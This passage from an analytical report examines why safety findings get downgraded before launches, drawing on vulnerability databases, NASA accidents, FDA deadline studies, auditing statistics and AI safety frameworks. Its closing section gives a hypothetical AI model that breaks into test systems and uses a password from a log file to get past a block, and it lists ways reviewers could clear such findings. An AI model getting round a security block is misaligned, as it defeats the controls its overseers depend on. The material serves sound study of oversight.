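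Severity labels on ordinary bug reports are no more consistent. Tian, Ali and colleagues (2015), in *On the Unreliability of Bug Severity Data*, examined duplicate reports, in which several people had described the same problem, from the open-source projects OpenOffice, Mozilla and Eclipse. About 51 per cent of these reports had inconsistent severity labels. They warned that labels on other bug reports might be unreliable too, and called for research to check.

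A manager who wants a bug removed from the list of release blockers can usually find a competent colleague who would honestly rate it lower, though it would be just as easy to find one who would rate it higher.

### Do outsiders make flaws sound worse than they are?

Software makers make the opposite complaint to Harris's, that people outside the project, who do not have to write the fix and may not know the code, rate flaws too high. Former staff of Microsoft's response centre told ProPublica that researchers expected immediate action on their findings and underestimated how hard it was to fix flaws quickly.

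Outsiders do have reasons to rate flaws as more serious. NVD analysts told Zhang and colleagues that when a description leaves out key information, they may have to assume the worst case. Another scoring body said its own ratings were more reliable because the NVD handled too many flaws to test each one in depth. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that some researchers may overstate a flaw's impact to qualify for a "bug bounty", a reward that companies pay for reports of flaws. They offer this as a plausible explanation for some of the disagreements they found, but they did not test it.

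Their figures don't fit either complaint very well, since vendors do not seem to be the most lenient scorers, or researchers the harshest. Where a score differed from the NVD's, research organisations tended to score about 1.1 points lower than other types of scorer, relative to the NVD, and vendors about 1.2 points higher. Bounty platforms showed no significant tendency in either direction. But the data cover only flaws published with a score, so a report that a vendor rejected at the outset, as Microsoft did with Harris's, might never appear in them.

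Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013), in *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, read more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects and found that 33.8 per cent of those filed as bugs were something else. They had led to new features, changes to the documentation or reorganised code rather than repairs. If other projects are similar, a manager who refiles a bug as a feature request will often be right. But these were mostly everyday reports, and the rate for security flaws could be quite different.

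Some participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues made a similar objection. Two of the items they rated were weaknesses that an attacker cannot exploit directly, such as a server that reveals which software it runs. One participant said that a missing precaution was not a vulnerability and should score zero. Most participants rated the server example Medium, so a team that must fix everything above Low before release would have to delay its launch to fix it.

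### Fewer second opinions in 2026

NIST, the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), used to provide a check on suppliers by scoring the severity of flaws itself, even when the supplier had already done so. It announced that from 15 April it would no longer routinely do this if the body that submitted the flaw had supplied a score (NIST, 2026). Anyone who wants a separate score can request one by email.

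NIST made the change because it could not keep up with submissions, which rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025 and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than a year before. The agency did not attribute the rise to AI, but SiliconANGLE (2026) named AI as one key driver. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 in 2025, its most productive year by far, and at that pace it would analyse fewer than half of the 2026 total.

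Many of the organizations that submit flaws are the vendors whose products contain them. Such a vendor now decides its own flaw's severity rating in the public database, unless somebody asks NIST to review it. Government mandates and the payment card industry's security rules rely on that database, so if a vendor rates a flaw Medium instead of High, its customers may have longer to install the fix.

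The loss may be smaller than it sounds, since the NVD often knew less about a flaw than the supplier did. Zhang and colleagues also report that suppliers and the NVD have recently agreed more often. Before 2025, 48 per cent of scoring bodies typically differed from the NVD on at least one of the eight answers, compared with 16 per cent from February 2025 to March 2026. They think fuller descriptions of flaws may be the reason. However, the comparison counted a flaw as an agreement if only the supplier had scored it. NIST now scores fewer flaws itself, so the same method would show agreement rising even if nobody's ratings had improved.

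## Does schedule pressure cause the downgrades?

Accident investigators work backwards from a disaster, and they often find a deadline. Before Columbia's last flight, NASA managers failed to log foam loss as an anomaly when they had a space station module to launch. The F-35 office wanted to finish development in 2018. But people rarely investigate successful launches. If managers also downgraded findings in a hurry before hundreds of safe launches, schedule pressure would explain less than it seems to.

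NASA's own study, *Recurring Causes of Human Spaceflight Mishaps during Flight Tests and Early Operations* (Barth, Lilley and colleagues, 2020), found and sorted 180 causes of eight mishaps, from the Apollo 1 fire in 1967 to the loss of the commercial craft SpaceShipTwo in 2014. Poor schedule control contributed to five of the eight, mostly because somebody had set an over-optimistic schedule. But the study had no comparison group of missions that went well. If poor schedule control was just as common in those missions, the five-in-eight figure would be no evidence that it causes mishaps. The same doubt applies to weak technical controls or risk management, which contributed to all eight mishaps.

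Downgrades could be more common on late projects even if the deadline did not influence anyone's judgement. A project often runs late because its engineers keep finding faults, which leaves it with both a tighter deadline and more findings that might be downgraded.

In the SpaceShipTwo case, the time pressure was on the regulator, the FAA. The craft's tail was designed to fold upwards to slow its descent, and the copilot was supposed to unlock it at 1.4 times the speed of sound. He unlocked it at about 0.8, the craft broke up, and he died. The builder's safety analysis had missed that a single human error could cause this. Barth and colleagues thought nobody should have considered the chance of such an error "remote" or "zero". The FAA might have caught the mistake, but pressure to approve permit applications within 120 days made it harder to evaluate this one thoroughly. Nobody needed to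 downgrade the risk, because the analysts had underestimated it from the start.

Barth and colleagues cite an earlier study of 88 incidents during ground work on the shuttle in 1981 and 1982, which attributed time pressure more to poor scheduling and coordination than to the overall schedule. Postponing a launch would therefore not necessarily relieve that pressure.

### Three explanations

Diane Vaughan, who coined the term "normalisation of deviance", told Columbia Magazine in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* that Challenger had at first "appeared to be a typical case of misconduct", with production pressure and broken rules. According to Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*, she spent a year reading about 5,000 pages of hearing testimony and decided about halfway through that she had made a tremendous mistake. The presidential commission had treated NASA's waivers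 as reckless, but Vaughan concludes, in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, that the supposed violations were "actions completely in accordance with NASA rules".

Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (new edition, 2015) explains how engineers' decisions could end in disaster even though they did not think they were gambling. When they saw unexpected damage, they analysed it and judged it acceptable. That judgement became the baseline for the next flight, so they compared slightly worse damage with what they had already accepted rather than with the original design. Vaughan devotes a chapter to production pressure, but she treats it as part of a culture that made continuing to fly seem normal.

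She was arguing against the view that managers made a deliberate trade-off. In the summary of that view by Psych Safety, a workplace safety website, NASA's managers were under schedule and budget pressure and knowingly overrode the engineers' objections. On this view, whoever lowers a rating knows that the risk is higher than the new rating implies and decides that the launch is worth it.

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, described a slower process in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). An organisation has to keep costs down, keep workloads bearable and avoid accidents. Managers notice overspending and workers notice overwork, but neither can easily see how close they are to an accident. So both keep finding cheaper and easier ways to work, and the organisation drifts towards the boundary of safe operation. One team may use up a safety margin that another team is relying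 on.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what an investigator would find.

| Explanation | What the records should look like | What honest staff would report |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation of deviance | Complete paperwork, in which each acceptance relies on earlier ones | They believed the fault was within known limits |
| Deliberate trade-off | A gap between the official rating and private messages, or a reason that mentions dates or money | Somebody knew the risk was higher than the entry showed |
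| Drift | Many small changes by different people, few of them big enough to need a review | Their own change was sensible, and nobody was adding the changes up |

The Columbia foam case fits Vaughan's explanation well, since the tank project defended each flight by pointing to earlier ones. Boeing's decision to present MCAS as part of an older system looks more like a trade-off, because employees wrote down that calling it new could mean more certification work and training. The Nimrod's history has elements of drift, such as pressure to save money and the loss of technical skills.

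The records do not always show which of these explanations is correct. A manager who knowingly downgrades a finding to save a launch has good reason to complete the paperwork and keep the motive out of emails, so complete records are consistent with both sincere belief and deception. Schedule pressure can also influence a decision that follows the rules. Two NASA officials said the agency approved the waiver for Challenger's booster joint so that a mission could fly, though the man who signed it denied this. Even if Vaughan is right that such waivers were legitimate, NASA could have granted one because of the launch date.

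### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The FDA's drug reviews make a better test than accident histories, because researchers can compare hundreds of approvals, including those of drugs that never caused trouble. Before 1992 the agency had no time limit for reviewing a new drug. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, and in return it had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time. It had six months for priority drugs, those expected to improve significantly on existing treatments, and twelve months for the rest. Congress cut the twelve-month limit to ten in 1997. If the agency missed its targets, it could lose tens of millions of dollars that paid for staff.

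In *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs approved shortly before their deadlines with other drugs. They reported that 14 per cent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 per cent of the others were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. The deadlines also helped cut the FDA's average review time from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

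The FDA challenged the data. Carpenter admitted that his team had left out "four or five of the black box warnings", but said the FDA had missed many too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures as 15 per cent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 per cent of 226 others. The correction reduced the gap from nearly fivefold to threefold. That is about 13 near-deadline drugs and 11 others, so a few missing warnings could make a large difference.

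Carpenter returned to the question with a new team, including Chattopadhyay, in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2011). Using 1,034 drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008, they first estimated how likely the agency was, in each month of a review, to approve a drug it had not yet approved. Once priority drugs had a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in either the fourth or the eighth.

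For standard drugs, the surge came in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and the tenth month became much busier after Congress moved the deadline to ten. The nature of the drugs does not easily explain this, since a new deadline would not make them ready two months sooner. This is strong evidence that deadlines affect when officials decide.

The evidence that deadlines make those decisions worse is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues followed 337 drugs and compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. They adjusted for the disease, the year, the company's experience, the drug's priority status and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference.

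| What happened after approval | Odds ratio for near-deadline drugs | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 | Yes |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 | Yes |
| A dosage form left the market | 1.54 | No |

An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 5 per cent chance of a new warning to about 15 per cent. These warnings are the closest thing in the study to a change of severity rating, because when the FDA adds one, it publicly rates a risk as more serious than it did at approval. Its reviewers may have underrated the risk because they were rushed, or wider use may have revealed a danger that the trials were too small to find.

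Carpenter and colleagues suspect that officials hurry, because they usually settle a drug's label at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained that they had too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors were concerned about a rush to finalise labels. Carpenter's team also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisers on fewer drugs after the deadlines came in. It may have consulted them even less on drugs approved just before a deadline, but only one of two statistical models showed a significant difference.

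#### Were the near-deadline drugs riskier anyway?

In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli say the follow-up study contained several clear data errors and omitted obvious confounding variables, which are other differences between the groups that could produce the same result. After they corrected the data and added controls, the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. In the paper, they don't dispute that approvals pile up before deadlines.

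All three also worked on a 2017 study by FDA officials, so they were defending their agency's decisions, just as Carpenter was defending his own earlier finding. That study, described by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, found that drugs that already had a boxed warning at approval were nearly four times as likely to receive another later. Carpenter and colleagues don't mention controlling for an initial warning. This omission would matter if the FDA tended to decide on such drugs just before its deadline, which is plausible because reviewers have more to discuss when a drug worries them.

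More recent data also show why the effect of speed is hard to isolate. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, by Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, covers 560 new drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. The FDA later took safety action on 130 of them. Among 260 of the more recent approvals, drugs reviewed for more than 400 days reached their first safety action in about a sixth of the time that other drugs took, though the estimate is imprecise. This is probably because drugs with difficult safety questions take longer to review. The same kind of difference could distort a comparison of drugs approved near a deadline with others.

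### Busy Decembers

Officials also hurry when no formal deadline is near. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) covers more than 8,000 drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If regulators spread their approvals evenly, about 8 per cent would fall in each month, but December had 15 per cent of the US approvals and 21 per cent of the others. Approvals also bunched in the last third of each month. They rose in the week before Thanksgiving only in the United States, and in the week before Lunar New Year only in the Asian countries.

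As far as Cohen and colleagues know, no country sets its regulators a quota for the calendar year. The FDA reports its output by a financial year that ends in September, so if officials were rushing to impress Congress, output should peak that month. The researchers think officials simply like to finish pending work before a break.

Drugs approved in December later had about 20 per cent more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs approved at other times. The European result was clearly significant, but the American one fell just short of the usual threshold for significance once the researchers compared drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month showed a similar pattern, as did drugs approved in the United States just before Thanksgiving. European data showed no such effect for that week, as one would expect if the holiday caused rushed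 approvals.

Cohen and colleagues also tested other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than the rest, so regulators did not seem to be saving their hardest cases for the end of the year. To check whether companies timed weak applications to come up for decision in December, the researchers worked out when each US application was due. Drugs due in December had no more adverse effects than others, and the excess appeared only among drugs the FDA approved that month.

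Reports of adverse effects are a rough measure of harm, because many effects go unreported and widely used drugs generate more reports. The American result held when the researchers adjusted for market size, but they could not observe how much the drugs helped patients. They estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. Even the low figure assumes that more careful reviews would have prevented all the extra reported deaths, so it is better read as an illustration than a count.

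Officials with a heavy workload in December could finish reviews just as quickly by rejecting drugs, so the workload alone does not explain why they would be lenient. Cohen and colleagues point out that people notice and count approvals, and that companies and patients complain about rejections, while the harm from a bad approval may take years to appear. A launch review has a similar imbalance, because lowering a finding's rating can finish the work on it that day, while raising the rating creates more work and may delay the launch.

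### Tired inspectors and lucky escapes

*How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), by Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel, examines safety findings more directly than the drug studies, which measure harm that appeared after a decision. It covers thousands of food-safety inspections. Inspectors cited fewer violations the longer they had already spent inspecting that day, and fewer when a visit threatened to keep them past their usual finishing time. They cited more after visiting a business with a poor result. No product launch or sales target was involved, and the inspectors may not have noticed they were doing this. A violation that a tired inspector fails to write down never receives a severity rating, so a later search for downgrades would miss it.

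Luck can also change how people judge a risk. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley asked people to assess the manager of an imaginary space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, escaped failure by luck, or failed. People rated the manager much more favourably after a lucky escape than after a failure. In another experiment, people who knew of earlier near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who did not, even though both groups were told the same odds of damage.

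These experiments support the central step in Vaughan's explanation, and they produced the effect without a deadline or a dishonest manager. Each time a shuttle landed safely with an eroded seal or missing foam, the people who had accepted the fault had reason to feel they had judged it correctly. But judging an invented mission takes a few minutes and carries no responsibility. NASA's engineers had years of data and colleagues who disagreed with them, which could have made them either more careful or more confident.

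### Testing the ratings directly

None of these studies followed a product's findings from their first severity ratings to launch. The evidence on actual changes of rating comes mostly from cases such as the F-35 meeting or the FDA's downgraded Indian plants. The published evidence on those two cases doesn't compare them with similar decisions made without the pressure. It is reasonable to believe that deadlines and lucky escapes make people more lenient, but nobody has measured how often that leniency leads them to lower a rating, or how many launches have gone ahead as a result.

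A researcher could find out whether schedule pressure causes the downgrades with enough change logs, including logs from launches that went well. Each entry would need the old and new ratings, the date and any evidence added in between. If downgrades greatly outnumbered upgrades in the last weeks before a launch, the ordinary inconsistency that Wunder and colleagues measured would not explain the difference.

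Schedule pressure might not be the cause. Engineers often finish their tests shortly before a launch, so justified downgrades should cluster then too. Launches that slip for an unrelated reason, such as a late payload, would help separate the two explanations, much as Congress's change to the FDA's deadline did. Downgrades that people make to meet the launch date would tend to move with it, while those based on test results would mostly still come when the tests ended.

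At most, schedule pressure explains some of the cases. Neither Microsoft's sign-on flaw nor the FDA's softened inspection results had much to do with a launch date. Even if a company removed every deadline from its reviews, its desire to sell the product could still lead it to downgrade findings.

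## How can a justified downgrade be told from an expedient one?

Suppose the company with the nine-seat aircraft logs every rating change. In the month before the first passenger flight, its reviewers change 12 ratings, 11 of them downward. If each change were as likely to go up as down, there would be 4,096 equally likely sequences of 12 changes. Only 13 of those contain 11 or more downgrades, so the chance of getting that many would be about 0.3 per cent.

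Honest reviewers have no reason to raise ratings as often as they lower them. The calculation assumes that they do, so an auditor who relies on it might conclude without sufficient grounds that the company met its launch criteria only by lowering ratings.

### Why an honest log can be lopsided

A rational estimate does not drift predictably. If reviewers expect next week's tests to lower their estimate of a risk on average, they already have grounds to lower it today. Once they have, the estimate they expect to hold after the tests, on average, equals their current one. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, use the property to build tests of whether someone's changing beliefs are rational.

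The rule concerns the average change, so it allows many small moves in one direction and a rare large one in the other. Say a finding has a 10 per cent chance of being catastrophic and is otherwise harmless, and a thorough investigation will settle which. Nine times in ten the estimate falls from 10 per cent to zero, and one time in ten it jumps to 100 per cent:

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 100% = 10%

If all 12 of the company's findings were like this and independent of each other, honest investigators would downgrade at least 11 of them 66 per cent of the time. An auditor should then expect a log like the company's, which had seemed to have only a 0.3 per cent chance of occurring.

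Good news can also arrive in small steps. Augenblick and Rabin imagine a politician who will win an election unless he makes a gaffe first. If the election is 30 days away and he has an even chance of lasting that long, then half the time an observer will correctly raise the estimate of his chance of winning 30 days in a row. With enough days in such a run, a standard test of the average change would wrongly find the observer irrational, however strict its threshold. Similarly, if a brake keeps working in test landings, the estimated risk of failure will fall slightly many times in a row, though one bad landing could reverse the decline.

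### Comparing expected harm

The auditor should therefore compare the average expected harm before and after the changes. Suppose each of the 12 findings had a 10 per cent chance of being a fault that would kill nine people. That is 0.9 expected deaths per finding and 10.8 in total.

| | Ratings lowered | Ratings raised | Expected deaths before | Expected deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log A | 11, to zero | 1, from 10% to 100% | 10.8 | 9.0 |
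| Log B | 11, to zero | 1, from 10% to 20% | 10.8 | 1.8 |

These logs contain the same number of changes, but five sixths of the expected harm has disappeared from log B. That is weak evidence about a single launch, because an honest investigation would clear all 12 findings 28 per cent of the time. Over five launches, with 60 such findings in total, honest investigations would confirm none as catastrophic only about 0.2 per cent of the time.

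This calculation works only if first ratings are best estimates. Some are set high as a precaution, such as the National Vulnerability Database's worst-case scores for poorly described flaws, and these should fall on average as more information comes in. A company that wants to explain a downgrade this way would have to record that the first rating was precautionary when it assigns it. Otherwise, it could use the same excuse for every later downgrade.

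The harm must also have a known upper limit. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when nobody knows the range of possible outcomes, any record of changing expected values could come from a rational person. An unlikely enough disaster can offset any number of reductions, so a manager could always say that the missing upward jump was very unlikely.

Failing the test does not show a motive, either. Augenblick and Rabin found that the estimates of more than 3,000 geopolitical forecasters, who had no launch to protect, moved about 20 per cent more than their gains in certainty justified. Somebody who misses evidence entirely can still pass. Boeing's hazard rating for MCAS would also pass, because it stayed the same while the function became more powerful.

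### Looking for the gate's influence

An auditor can better judge downgrades by comparing ratings that a launch depends on with ratings that it doesn't. Any difference would have at least one innocent explanation that the auditor would need to rule out.

| Comparison | What expedient downgrades would look like | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking and non-blocking findings | Reviewers lower the blocking ones much more often | Blocking findings get more investigation |
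| Before and after the gate | Ratings fall before launch and climb back afterwards | Use in service brings new evidence |
| Estimates near the limit | Many revised estimates land just under it and few just over | Engineers design the product to meet the limit |
| Later outcomes | Downgraded findings cause more harm than those that started at the lower rating | Downgraded findings may sit near the top of the lower band |

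Random error complicates the comparison of blocking and non-blocking findings. Some findings are in the top category only because a reviewer overrated them by chance, and those will tend to be downgraded on a second review. *Martingale Score* (2025) tests language models by checking whether their current estimate predicts its next change, which it should not. But *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that this test and a similar one can label a rational agent as over-reacting, apparently because of noise in the reported estimates. A better test would be to look at a company that lowered its launch-blocking threshold from High to Medium. If downgrades then became common among Medium findings, noise would not explain it.

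Bunching is easier to see because it shows up in the final numbers alone. Pollution readings, for example, have bunched just below a legal limit. The FDA also tells drug makers to be careful with a batch whose strength is low but within specification, since someone may have mixed it wrongly. An auditor who also had the first estimates could check whether the cluster was there from the start or appeared when reviewers revised them.

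Outcomes are the most direct evidence of whether the lower ratings were right, but they take a long time to collect. Suppose 12 of 200 downgraded findings later cause an incident, compared with 4 of 200 that had the lower rating from the start. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.07 for that threefold difference, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. For a hazard that causes one accident in a million flights, the company might retire the aircraft before it had enough data.

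### When every recheck is honest

Reviewers can bias the count of serious findings even if they get every recheck right. Suppose 20 of a company's 100 findings are truly serious, and its reviewers have rated 20 as serious, but they have called four serious findings minor and four minor ones serious. They then recheck only the 20 they rated serious, since those could hold up the launch. They correctly downgrade four, but never recheck the four serious findings they had called minor, so the count falls to 16 when it should be 20.

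| | First ratings | After rechecking the 20 rated serious | After rechecking all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings rated serious | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Serious findings rated minor | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Minor findings rated serious | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The company has made four downgrades, all of them correct, but it now undercounts its serious findings by a fifth. An auditor who examined each downgrade separately would find nothing wrong.

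The FDA warns makers of diagnostic tests about the same problem. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9 per cent. The maker re-examines only the nine disagreements with a more reliable method and corrects the older test's results, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5 per cent. This procedure could only raise the figure, and the FDA points out that settling the disagreements by coin toss would have raised it too. Both tests were also wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, but the maker did not re-examine those patients.

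The FDA's remedy is to recheck at least some of the results nobody disputes. If the aircraft company rechecked a random 20 of the 80 findings it labelled minor, it would have a 69 per cent chance of catching at least one of the four that were serious. Researchers can also leave the totals unrevised. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test supported the new system's result in 55 of 86 disagreements, but the researchers did not reclassify any results.

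It is reasonable to recheck alarming findings first, since a false alarm can delay a launch by months. The AI developer Anthropic did something similar when it went back to staff whose survey answers had been alarming. But it is a mistake to treat the findings that remain after such a recheck as a fair count of the danger.

People also check unexpected results more closely when they have no launch to protect. *Error detection bias in research* describes a researcher going back over code carefully when the results were unexpected, and sometimes finding an error. One remedy is blind analysis, which Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended in an essay reported by Stanford News (2015). Somebody alters the data so that the scientists don't learn their results until the analysis is mostly finished. A safety reviewer could similarly recheck a finding without knowing its first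 rating or whether it blocked the launch.

#### Testing until something passes

Repeated checks are more dangerous when each one can be wrong. If a bad batch of medicine has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test, it has a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five attempts. FDA's *Investigating Out-of-Specification (OOS) Test Results for Pharmaceutical Production* (2022) uses the term "testing into compliance" for repeating a test until it passes and then ignoring the failures.

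The guidance tells companies to set the maximum number of retests in advance and to keep all the original data. They may throw out a failing result only if they have documented something that could reasonably have caused it. They also may not turn a failure into a pass by averaging it with passing retests. If a drug must contain 90 to 110 per cent of its stated dose, a first result of 89 and retests of 90 and 91 average 90, which is within the limits, but the retests tend to confirm the failure.

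A company can release a batch after an unexplained test failure. In the FDA's example, the first result is 89.5 per cent and seven retests all fall between 98.8 and 99.1 per cent. The laboratory finds no error, the manufacturing records look normal and the other tests agree with the retests. The quality unit might then conclude that the first result was wrong. That result stays in the record, so anyone who disagrees can find it.

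### Judging a single downgrade

An auditor with only one downgrade to examine has no totals to compare, but a sound change should have four marks:

- The reviewers have evidence that they did not have when they set the first rating.
- They would have raised the rating on equally good evidence pointing the other way.
- The person who proposed the change is not responsible for the launch date.
- Somebody wrote down the reason.

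Reviewers can use the no-drift rule to check the standard for upgrades. *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains that if one result of a test would make somebody more confident, the opposite result must make them less confident. Before a test, reviewers can write down which results would lower the rating and which would raise it. If the aircraft company planned a thousand landings on dry runways in still air, and no likely result would have raised the brake's rating, a clean run should not lower it much.

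One downgrade with most of these marks came from the OpenSSL project, which maintains a free library that programs use to encrypt internet traffic. In October 2022 an outside auditor reported a flaw that let an attacker overwrite four bytes of memory. The project rated it Critical because flaws of that kind can let attackers run their own code remotely. It warned organisations on 25 October and downgraded the flaw to High on 1 November, the day it released the fix.

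According to OpenSSL's *CVE-2022-3786 and CVE-2022-3602* (2022), several organisations tested the flaw during that week. On certain versions of Linux, the four bytes landed in memory the program was not yet using, so nothing happened. Many modern platforms also had protections that would usually turn an attack into a crash. OpenSSL's written policy reserved Critical for flaws where running code remotely was "considered likely in common situations", and the project no longer thought this one qualified. Its public advisory, OpenSSL (2022), gave the old rating, the new one and the reason for the change.

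The project had also raised a severity rating. In January 2015 it rated a flaw Low because it thought few servers supported the outdated encryption that an attack required. Studies then showed that such servers were far more common than it had thought, and in March the project raised the rating to High (OpenSSL, 2015). One upgrade seven years earlier is only modest evidence that the project would also have raised a rating in 2022 if new findings had warranted it.

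OpenSSL does less well on the proposer's independence, since it was downgrading a flaw in its own product on its own release day. The organisations that sent in test results may have had deadlines too. Phoronix's *OpenSSL Outlines Two High Severity Vulnerabilities* reports that the flaws had delayed Fedora 37, a version of Linux, until mid-November. But the downgrade did not let anyone skip the fix. OpenSSL released the fix the same day and urged users to install it as soon as possible, and Fedora had delayed its release to include it.

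The project admitted that it could not check every platform and that an attacker might still be able to run code on some. It knew of no working attack, but that was weak evidence on the day of release. The downgrade looks justified mainly because outsiders supplied new test results, a written criterion already existed, and the project had little to gain.

The recorded reason for three of the 19 F-35 downgrades in 2018 was an instruction from the programme's director of engineering. Even a written reason and new evidence do not always justify a downgrade. Marshall had both when it decided in March 1984 that O-ring erosion did not need to delay shuttle launches, but one of its engineers had already questioned Thiokol's evidence.

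## Where could a finding be reclassified in an AI safety case?

A company has at least six ways to stop a safety finding from blocking an AI model's launch without changing the model. It can decide that the model is below a danger threshold, that its tests revealed everything the model can do, that the safeguards are good enough, or that a worrying action by the model was a harmless mistake. It can also reinterpret its own rules, or treat the release as a minor update that needs no new review.

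### How a launch review works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's reviews of AI abilities that could lead to severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. The company tracks three such abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research.

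Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical, which mark levels of dangerous ability. A model that reaches High needs added safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet that standard.

OpenAI staff choose in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. Before a release, they run the tests and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report covers how the model could cause severe harm, how well each safeguard works and how much risk remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, which judges the threshold and the safeguards and recommends what to do. Top leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security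 Committee oversees the decisions. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

If leadership released a model against the group's advice, its decision would resemble a waiver, and the objection would stay on record. No override is needed if the group itself decides that the safeguards are sufficient. Under the risk rules at NASA Ames, projects could avoid their senior council in a similar way.

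Outsiders mostly see the system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards that the developer publishes with the model. OpenAI promises to disclose its test results and reasoning for major releases, though it may summarise or redact them.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. The May 2025 version allowed a launch if the model was far enough below the thresholds or the stricter safeguards were ready. If a model needed safeguards that Anthropic could not implement immediately, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels".

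Anthropic substantially rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and had reached version 3.4 by July. The policy now centres on a roadmap of safety goals and on risk reports, in which the company presents its argument about how dangerous its models are. Under an April change, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, can request an outside review of a risk report and approves the reviewers. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls flexibility the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the rewrite broke promises that people had relied on. A less rigid threshold gives staff less reason to classify a finding as just below it, but also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when the company has crossed it.

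Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds for its models. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes its rule that when a model reaches a threshold, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review and approve the response plan. The rule lists three councils as examples, so readers can't tell which would be the severity owner for a particular model.

### A short safety case, marked up

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls a system "safe enough" if it does not pose unacceptable risk. Suppose a developer using OpenAI's framework claims that its new coding model is safe enough to release to paying customers. Its safety case on cyberattacks has three parts.

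| Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model has not reached the Critical threshold | It broke into 2 of 40 well-protected test systems, with one attempt at each |
| Safeguards will stop customers from misusing it | It refused 1,900 of 2,000 harmful requests, and a monitor looks for people who keep trying |
| It will not attack systems on its own initiative | In 1,000 trial tasks it broke a security rule once, when it used a password from a log file to get past a block |

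The two break-ins, the 100 harmful requests that the model answered, and the borrowed password could each hold up the launch. Reviewers could clear them as follows.

| Question | Answer that lets the launch go ahead | What would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the model reached the threshold? | Two break-ins are too few | The company chose the number before the test |
| Did testing draw out its full ability? | One attempt per system was enough | More attempts with better tools produce no more break-ins |
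| Do the safeguards suffice? | The monitor will catch persistent attackers | Outside testers persist and get caught |
| How bad was the misaligned act? | The model was over-eager, not evasive | It obeys an explicit ban when testers repeat the task |
| What do the framework's words mean? | An engineer restarted the model during both break-ins, so it had human help | The break-ins fail when a simple script does the restarting |
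| Is this a new model? | It is an update, and the old reports still apply | It scores no higher than its predecessor on the same tests |

The Critical threshold leaves room for honest disagreement. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", but OpenAI doesn't say how many systems count as "many". The Safety Advisory Group considers the test scores but makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, which is sensible when a test may be faulty. It can also order a "deep dive", such as work by outside experts. If it did so only after alarming scores, it would undercount dangerous models, just as reviewers would undercount serious findings if they rechecked only those they had rated serious. OpenAI also plans periodic deep dives to validate the automated tests, which would reduce this bias if they included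 models with reassuring scores.

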